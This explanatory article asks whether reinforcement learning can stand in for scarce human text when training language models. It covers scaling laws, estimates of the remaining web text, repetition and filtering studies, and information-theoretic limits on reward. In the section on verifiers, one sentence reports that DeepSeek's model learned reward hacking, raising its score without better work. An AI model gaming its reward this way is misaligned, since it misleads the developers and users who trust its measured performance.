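# Reinforcement learning and the data wall: can reward replace human text in training language models?

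## How language models learn from text and from reward

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text. People wrote nearly all of that text. The "data wall" is the disputed claim that the limited supply of good human text will stop or sharply slow progress in language models.

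Since late 2024, developers have put much more effort into a second kind of training, reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An RL run on mathematics needs only problems and their answers, because the model writes everything else. RL is therefore an obvious candidate to replace the missing text, though a model learns very differently from reward than from text.

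### Predicting the next token

Models read and write in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The 16.2 billion words of web text in its dataset came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

In pretraining, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The average penalty over many tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. After each batch of text, training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Nobody has to label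 the text, because each next token serves as the label.

The cost of all this follows a simple rule. Computing a prediction takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token, if one ignores some smaller terms, as Kaplan and colleagues do. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the usual form:

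C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer with more compute can therefore enlarge the model, feed it more text, or do both. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula for what each choice buys, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) sets out:

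L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no predictor could remove, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, N, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of text, D. The constants in both terms come from experiments. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the second term vanishes but the third doesn't change, so in this formula a fixed supply of text limits how low the loss can go.

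Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. By the compute rule, a hundredfold increase in compute then calls for ten times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated about 3.5 times as much text for the same increase. The two studies counted parameters differently (Kaplan's left out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), but both found that larger training runs need more text.

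### One step of reinforcement learning

RL post-training starts from a pretrained model. For example, the model might be asked to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, which is 9. The model writes 16 rollouts, each a complete attempt with its own reasoning and final answer. A checker gives a reward of 1 to every rollout whose final answer is 9 and 0 to the rest. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right.

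The mean reward is then 4/16 = 0.25. Each rollout gets a weight, its reward minus the mean:

- a correct rollout gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- a wrong rollout gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

For each token in the rollouts, training now computes the change in parameters that would make that token more probable at its position, and multiplies the change by the weight of the whole rollout. Tokens in the four correct attempts become more probable, and tokens in the twelve wrong ones become less probable. The model should then solve similar problems slightly more often than one time in four.

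Reinforcement learning (RL) uses arithmetic close to that of pretraining, which also raises the probability of particular tokens. In RL, however, the model generates the tokens, and the weight on them can be negative, which lowers their probability.

The procedure is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Standard GRPO also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes them about +1.73 and −0.58 in this example. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue against that division because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. They also drop a correction for length that reduces the penalty for long wrong answers. Their version gives the undivided weights of +0.75 and −0.25.

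Each rollout receives a single score at the end, which applies equally to every token. If a correct rollout followed a wrong approach before recovering, training reinforces the wrong approach too. The model also learns only from differences in score within the group. If all 16 rollouts succeed, or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard.

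RL therefore has to start with a model that has already learned from text. Before any RL, Liu and colleagues gave several pretrained models eight tries at each of a set of competition problems, and every model solved some of them. If a model had never produced a correct answer, it would have had no reward to learn from. So the practical question is whether RL can replace the further trillions of tokens that developers want but may not find.

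*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a full run in detail. The model R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The run passed through its question set 1.6 times, so each question yielded about 26 rollouts on average. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave the model no human-written solutions to imitate during this run.

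A verifier is whatever scores a rollout, whether a program, another model or a person. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) lists unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly) and exact-match checks of an answer. DeepSeek used both, comparing final answers in mathematics and running test cases on code. Helpfulness has no such test, so for its later model R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Long training against the reward model's score led to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the work getting better.

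An environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model acts, and the verifier that scores the result. For the remainder problem, it is little more than a question and an answer checker. For software work, it might be a copy of a code repository, a command line and a set of tests. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* gives the example of a mathematics task with a textbook on disk that the model has to read first.

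Between pretraining and RL, many developers add mid-training, which is further next-token training on text selected to prepare the model for the RL tasks. It can greatly affect what RL achieves. Liu and colleagues found that additional pretraining on mathematics raised the performance that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, could reach under RL. Some gains that seem to come from reward may therefore come from well-chosen text.

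### Three claims inside the data wall

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the data wall on 13 December 2024, while accepting an award at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). He said computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". He also compared training data to fossil fuel and spoke of "peak data", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*.

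By then the turn to RL had begun. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved an average of 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and its scores kept rising as OpenAI spent more compute on RL. DeepSeek's recipe followed in January 2025. By 2026, according to Vedder, most training compute went into RL environments.

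"Data wall" bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

**Good text is running short relative to demand.** This claim depends on estimates of how much good text exists and how fast demand for it is growing. In his lecture slides *Back to the future*, Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University describes the shortage as approaching, because internet data has been vast enough so far but compute has been growing much faster. *Fast and Simplex* already treats the supply of high-quality tokens as an emerging bottleneck.

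The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that more compute without more text gains little, and Kaplan and colleagues had observed diminishing returns when either model size or data grew while the other stayed fixed. But the formula describes only one way of training. Hashimoto reports experiments that used a deliberately tiny corpus of 200 million tokens to test what unlimited compute could achieve. Repeating the text and enlarging the model stopped helping at around 600 million parameters. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, bigger models kept improving, toward an estimated best loss of about 3.43. Combining the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimate to 3.17. These limits are extrapolations, and frontier models train on vastly more text, but the changes in training lowered the estimated best loss considerably without any new text.

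Sutskever believed that something else could replace human text. In the same talk, he named agents, synthetic data (text that models write) and more computation when a model answers as ways forward. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called the data "very clearly finite" and listed RL among the things to do next. He also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

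Progress stalls only if all three claims are true. If text were plentiful, there would be no shortage, and a shortage would matter little if developers could compensate with compute or find another source of learning. RL bears mainly on the last claim, and the answer may vary by subject. RL could replace text for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but do much less for history or law.

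### Three measures of sample efficiency

OpenAI described o1's training as "highly data-efficient". A year later an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), reached what looks like the opposite verdict on the same kind of training. Most of the conflict goes away once one asks what each side is counting. Sample efficiency is improvement per unit of something, and there are at least three candidates for the something:

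- Human-data efficiency is improvement per unit of human-made material, such as text, prompts, tasks or answers.
- Rollout efficiency is improvement per rollout.
- Compute efficiency is improvement per FLOP of training.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two methods can differ. Two teams start from the same pretrained model with 10 billion parameters, and both raise its score on a mathematics test by ten points. One team trains it to predict the tokens of 10,000 human-written solutions, each 1,000 tokens long. The other uses RL on 1,000 problems with known answers, with 64 rollouts per problem and 5,000 tokens per rollout. Imitation takes the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. RL takes about eight, because the model generates each token (two FLOP per parameter) and then learns from it (six).

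| | Imitating solutions | RL from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made items | 10,000 worked solutions | 1,000 problems with answers |
| Rollouts | none | 64,000 |
| Tokens in training | 10 million | 320 million |
| Training compute | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

RL gained the same ten points with a tenth of the human-made items and about 43 times the compute. Its advantage in human labor is probably larger than tenfold, since writing a bare answer takes less work than writing a full solution. Rollout efficiency can't be used to compare these two teams, because one of them made no rollouts. It can be used to compare RL methods, but it can mislead there too. If a third team gained the same ten points from 32,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, it would be twice as efficient per rollout as the RL team but no more efficient per FLOP.

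OpenAI did not define "data-efficient", but the phrase fits the first row of the table best. The Oxford essay, which is about compute, argues that RL on long tasks gives a model far less information per FLOP than pretraining does, because the model may generate thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one verdict of success or failure. As the essay acknowledges, this information is an upper limit on what the model could learn. A bit about whether a proof works may also be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty web comment.

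Human-data efficiency matters most for the data wall because human text is in short supply. But a method that saves text by using more compute helps only as long as someone can pay for the compute.

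## How much human text is left and how far it stretches

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It forecasts that language models will use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval) if trends continue.

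### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

The calculation starts with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and one token is about four bytes. Multiplying the number of pages by the tokens per page gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Each input is uncertain (the index could hold anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages), so the researchers repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from each range. The median result was 510 trillion tokens.

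Villalobos and colleagues then corrected for quality, judging 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text to be usable. Much web text teaches a model little, and they based this range on earlier experiments in which models did best when developers discarded a large part of it. They also adjusted for repetition, which increases the effective supply of text because a model can read the same text several times. A formula from 2023 suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size, but they capped the factor at 5 because reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes.

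For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves 102 trillion, and if repetition triples their value, the effective stock is 306 trillion. The headline figure therefore already includes the benefit of repetition, and the amount of distinct, usable text is only about 100 trillion tokens.

Private messages and closed social networks hold much more, and would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use most of it, because of privacy, legal risk and the fact that it is split among rival companies. Using it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

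The dates come from comparing this stock with demand. Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the researchers assumed the web's text would grow by at most 10% a year. They projected demand by combining the trend in dataset size with a forecast based on future computing power. In the median case, demand overtook the stock in 2028.

This is a forecast, and Epoch AI has revised its forecasts before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Two findings by other researchers then raised the estimate of usable text. Carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and repeating text did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI kept its estimate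 of the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and still thought that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. It also expected growth in the use of human text to slow, because developers were moving compute to reasoning training, which needs much less human text.

### How much text a training run needs

Hoffmann and colleagues' results are often boiled down to a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the compute rule C = 6 × N × D, this fixes how much text a given amount of compute calls for. Since N = D/20,

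C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

and therefore D = √(C/0.3).

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs √(3.3 × 10²⁶), or about 18 trillion tokens, for a model with about 910 billion parameters. In the other direction, 300 trillion tokens are enough for 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Sixteen times the text supports 270 times the compute. (Villalobos and colleagues give a limit of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because they project an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens by 2028.)

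The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train one on more text, which is called overtraining. If training compute stays the same, the text needed grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter.

| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Largest run that 300 trillion tokens support |
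|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 | 41 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 200 | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2,000 | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on roughly 200 tokens per parameter. In Epoch AI's simplified model of costs and revenues, a developer could maximize profit with as many as 2,000, and at that ratio the stock of human text would have run out by 2025. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models do reach 2,000. One reason they give is that models generate enormous numbers of tokens during RL, which costs less with a smaller model. Because this favors smaller models trained on more text, RL can increase the demand for human text as well as offer a substitute for it.

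Sparse models increase the demand for text further. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many of the layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model may have a trillion parameters but use only 30 billion for any one token. Compute depends on the active parameters, so a fixed amount of compute can train the model on more tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to more than 280 training runs. Its best model with 32 experts needs 2.6 times as many tokens as its best ordinary ("dense") model at 10²⁰ FLOP, but only 1.5 times as many at 10²² FLOP. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also found that sparser models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. Since the gap in the first paper narrows as compute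 grows, sparsity may add less to demand in the largest runs than these small experiments suggest.

Developers of open models have published figures that show both habits. The 2025 entries below come from *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of developers' disclosures, and the 2026 entries come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

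| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 720 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 180 |
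| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,310 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 2,080 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 |

By the compute rule, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with that much compute at 20 tokens per parameter would have needed fewer than 6 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion.

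Even so, these datasets have grown more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues projected. They took 10 trillion tokens as the typical size of the largest datasets in 2024, which would have reached 58 trillion by 2026 at 2.4-fold growth a year. The largest figure in the table is 36 trillion, from May 2025. Some developers are still adding text. Z.ai used 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

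These numbers are only a rough guide. OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so the table may leave out the models trained on the most text. The counts can also include repeated text and model-generated text, so they can overstate how much unique human text was used.

### Reading the same text again

For years, developers mostly trained on each document once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) showed that repetition helps, with diminishing returns, and that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. It also found that mixing in computer code could double the available data. Epoch AI's repetition factor comes from the paper's formula. A known weakness of the formula is that it never predicts harm from another pass, although in practice extra passes can make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues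 excluded most of the runs where this happened when they fitted the formula.

A newer study, Chai and Xiong's *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), avoids the problem by measuring the value of repeated tokens directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated text and on fresh text to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss. Suppose a model that reads a billion tokens five times does as well as one that reads 3 billion different tokens once. The first model's 4 billion repeated tokens helped as much as 2 billion fresh ones would have, so each was worth half a fresh token.

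A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. At those points, the repeated text was equivalent to about 3 times as much fresh text in the first case and 5.5 times as much in the second, close to the range Epoch AI assumed. Overtrained models, which need the most text, can therefore be trained on the most repetitions of it.

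However, when Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed and made the model bigger, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. Beyond that number, more compute made the models worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than the single pass. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next did more harm than spreading the repeats across the whole run.

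Sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) models increase the demand for tokens, but they tolerate repeated text less well than dense models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, held the total number of training tokens fixed and replaced a growing share with repeats. Performance began to decline at 8 passes for dense models and at 4 for MoE models. The MoE models kept their usual advantage over dense ones up to 16 passes and lost it at 32. The decline depended on total parameters, which suggests that unused experts still give the model room to memorize. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, let MoE models beat dense ones even at 64 passes, but no method matched training on all fresh text.

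At least one recent developer stayed well inside these limits. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a main training mix of 16.35 trillion tokens, which repetition increased to about 23 trillion, an average of 1.4 passes.

### Using more compute on the same text

The experiments with a 200-million-token corpus in Hashimoto's lecture slides come from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The baseline was the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, which reached a loss of 3.75 when tuned as well as possible.

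Weight decay is the penalty on large parameter values that lowered the estimated limit to 3.43. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that a value about 30 times higher worked best for their largest models. Adding ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, lowered the estimate further to 3.17.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Kim and colleagues calculated how much text the standard approach would need to match each improvement. They based this on measurements of the standard approach on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Heavier weight decay lowered loss as much as using 2.29 times as much text would, and the full combination lowered it as much as using 5.17 times as much. Both figures rely on extrapolating to infinitely large models. Among the systems the team trained, the best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, matched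 the standard approach with 2.09 times as much text, and the best ensemble, made of five such models, matched it with 3.75 times as much. The standard approach already repeated its text, so these gains come on top of those from repetition.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, but distillation can remove most of that compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

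They also tried the methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a collection of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The paper describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison overstates the benefit of the new methods because the model trained on more text kept its original training settings. Better settings alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

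The main obstacle is compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter models were 140 times larger than the recommended size for 200 million tokens, based on the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and the best single model made eight passes over its text. Training it took more than 1,000 times the compute needed to train a model of the recommended size for one pass. At the same ratio of parameters to tokens, a model trained on DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would need about 230 trillion parameters. A developer can get part of the benefit from a smaller increase in compute, but nobody could apply the full method to a frontier dataset soon.

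### Choosing better text

Developers can also choose their text more carefully. Patel and Han measured how much this had helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which was built by using a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a much larger crawl.

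The models were tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on the 2025 text needed 12.0 times less compute to reach a given score than models trained on the 2019 text. Six years of better model recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could combine them.

Those numbers are for runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run above. Patel and Han suspect that selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text without losing much else. They add that many changes to models in those years were meant to make larger training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

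The factor of 12 measures compute efficiency, and filtering achieves this gain by throwing text away. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered collection, keeps only 1% to 2% of the crawl it starts from. Discarding so much suits a developer with more text than compute, but a developer at the data wall is short of text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how filtering affects training when compute is plentiful. They took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of various sizes on each until further training stopped helping. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Models of 330 million parameters or more even benefited from web pages with their words shuffled into random order. This suggests that the text Epoch AI's quality correction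 removes becomes useful as compute grows. That may take a long time, since Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole 240-trillion-token crawl would beat a moderately filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 40 times the compute that Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens would support.

At smaller scales, filtering still gives better results in some tests. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared German models trained repeatedly on a small, dense selection with models trained only on new, randomly chosen text. The models trained on the selection stayed ahead well past four passes, and their advantage grew with model size. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, found that one pass over raw web text beat 32 passes over a strictly filtered version, and expected something in between to work best. How strictly to filter seems to depend on how many times the developer would have to repeat the remaining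 text.

### Shortage and compensation

The evidence supports the claim that good text is running short relative to demand, although none of the datasets in the table above uses most of it. The largest, at 36 trillion tokens, is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text behind Epoch AI's estimate. If datasets again grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach that amount in about 15 months. At the slower growth rate since 2024, they would take longer.

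The claim that compute can't make up for the shortage is much weaker. Even with ordinary training methods, a developer who ran out of text could keep enlarging the model. Epoch AI estimates that the gains would eventually level off at the equivalent of about 100 times more compute at the usual balance of text and parameters. Kim and colleagues showed that better methods can lower the prediction error at which improvement levels off. But they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and nobody has shown that the same gains hold for a corpus 60,000 times larger.

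If these gains in data efficiency did hold, they would delay the shortage of text by a few years. Kim and colleagues cite growth of about fourfold a year in pretraining compute, against 3% a year in web text. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, four times the compute requires twice the text, so a method that made each token as useful as five would cover a little over two years of growth.

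## How much a model can learn from one rollout

If good text runs short, RL would have to teach models some of what they would have learned from more text. In an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt that it can teach them much, because the single reward for a long rollout contains very little information. His arithmetic is sound, but it only caps how many bits a model can get from its rewards, and a well-pretrained model may need very few.

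### Bits from text and bits from reward

Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. If a model gives probability p to the token that turns out to be correct, seeing that token provides −log₂(p) bits of information. A token with probability 1/2 provides 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 provides 2 bits, and one the model was certain of provides none. This is the same quantity as the pretraining penalty, with a different base for the logarithm.

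A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible values, so it can never provide more than 1 bit. If the model passes with probability p, the average information is at most

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass provides −log₂(p) bits and happens a share p of the time. A failure provides −log₂(1 − p) bits and happens the rest of the time. For a task whose whole answer is one token, the same p goes into both formulas:

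| Probability of the correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Most bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 82 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

The last row roughly describes an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens. It could learn the answer by seeing it once, but with rewards alone it would need about 100,000 guesses on average to get its first pass.

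A small experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, found a gap of about this size. Tiny neural networks had to memorize one number out of N. Networks that saw the number learned it in 2 attempts, whatever N was. Networks given only a pass-or-fail reward took 19 attempts when N was 10, 129 when it was 100 and 599 when it was 500. At N = 100, that is 65 times as many attempts, compared with the 82-fold gap in the table. A version with language models didn't work, since only 3 of 120 runs learned the task.

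The right answer always contains at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who knows the answer can mark any attempt. The formulas seem to show the opposite when the pass rate is above 50%. At 99%, for example, H(p) is 0.08 bits and −log₂(p) is only 0.01. But H(p) is only an upper limit, because part of the uncertainty it measures comes from the model's own random choice of what to write.

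The longer the rollout, the less information the reward provides per token compared with text. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but text is fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A 10,000-token rollout provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 1/30,000 of the pretraining figure. That length is realistic for RL on mathematics in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 generated up to 32,000 tokens per problem. Agents that do hours of software work generate far more, and Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt. At that length, the reward provides about one three-millionth as much information per token as text does.

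The effects of low pass rates and long rollouts multiply. At a 1% pass rate, a million-token rollout provides at most 0.08 bits, and the ratio falls to about one in 37 million. Counting compute instead of tokens hardly changes these figures, since RL takes about eight FLOP per parameter per token, compared with six for pretraining.

The 3-bit figure is rough. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at around 1 bit per token. Using that figure would cut the gap to a third of its size, but it would still be very large.

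### Why learning is fastest near a 50% pass rate

H(p) is highest at p = 0.5, when the result is hardest to guess. The training update follows a similar pattern. In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a share p of the rollouts is correct and each of these gets the weight 1 − p, so the upward push averages p(1 − p) over all rollouts. The downward push on the wrong rollouts is equally large. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, about 25 times less. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same factor, and *Prompt replay* (2026) shows that the expected improvement from a training step is largest at 50%.

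Low pass rates also make updates noisy. Suppose a model generates 16 rollouts for a problem that it solves 1% of the time. In 85% of cases, every rollout fails and the model learns nothing. When one rollout does pass, it gets a weight of +0.94 and each of the others gets −0.06. Training then also reinforces the successful rollout's wrong turns and lucky guesses, because there is no other success to compare it with. At a 50% pass rate, about eight rollouts are reinforced, and quirks that appear in only one of them mostly average out.

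In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio. When the pass rate p is below 25% or above 75%, the ratio is less than 4Np(1 − p), where N is the number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts and a 1% pass rate, the limit is 0.63, so the noise outweighs the signal. More rollouts raise the limit but use more compute. According to a September 2025 notice at the top of the preprint, the team is investigating an issue that could change its results. But the conclusion that a model learns little when pass rates are extreme doesn't depend on this proof. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

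Zhang and colleagues also showed how common useless problems are. They took 1,000 problems from a widely used mathematics training set and had two Qwen models try each one 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved 34% of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model never solved 26%.

Choosing problems of medium difficulty helps in practice. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training program predicted the model's pass rate on each puzzle and selected puzzles with predicted rates near 30%, 50% or 70%. Selecting near 50% worked best. Selecting near 30% gave too many puzzles the model never solved, and selecting near 70% gave too many it always solved.

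The best pass rate depends on how the algorithm weights problems, so it isn't always exactly 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, changes the factor p(1 − p) to its square root. A problem with a 1% pass rate then gets a fifth of the weight of a 50% problem, rather than a twenty-fifth. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that gives hard problems still more weight, though no weighting helps with a problem that the model never solves. In tests on mazes and school mathematics, models trained with this method solved a larger share of their training problems at least once than models trained with GRPO.

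Pass rates also rise as the model improves, so a developer needs a steady supply of harder problems. Ord notes that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, where failures are so rare that the model learns almost nothing from most rollouts.

### How little RL has to store

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million rollouts in training, so its rewards contained at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, that is as much information as 1.8 million tokens of text, or about a dozen novels. Pretraining on another dozen novels would be very unlikely to raise a model's AIME score as much as R1-Zero's training did. Each bit of reward must therefore have raised the score far more than an average bit of text would.

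Even 5.3 million bits is an overestimate. If 16 rollouts on a problem produce only four different final answers, the rewards can show which of the four is right or that none of them is. That makes five possibilities, so the whole group provides at most log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits of information about the answer.

The estimate for text is also generous. Ord checked his figure of 3 bits per token by assuming that GPT-4 had about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, which gives roughly 3 bits of storage per token, counting every bit in the model file. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines suggests that networks can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, or only 0.2 bits per training token. At that rate, text would still provide about 2,000 times as much information per token as a 10,000-token rollout.

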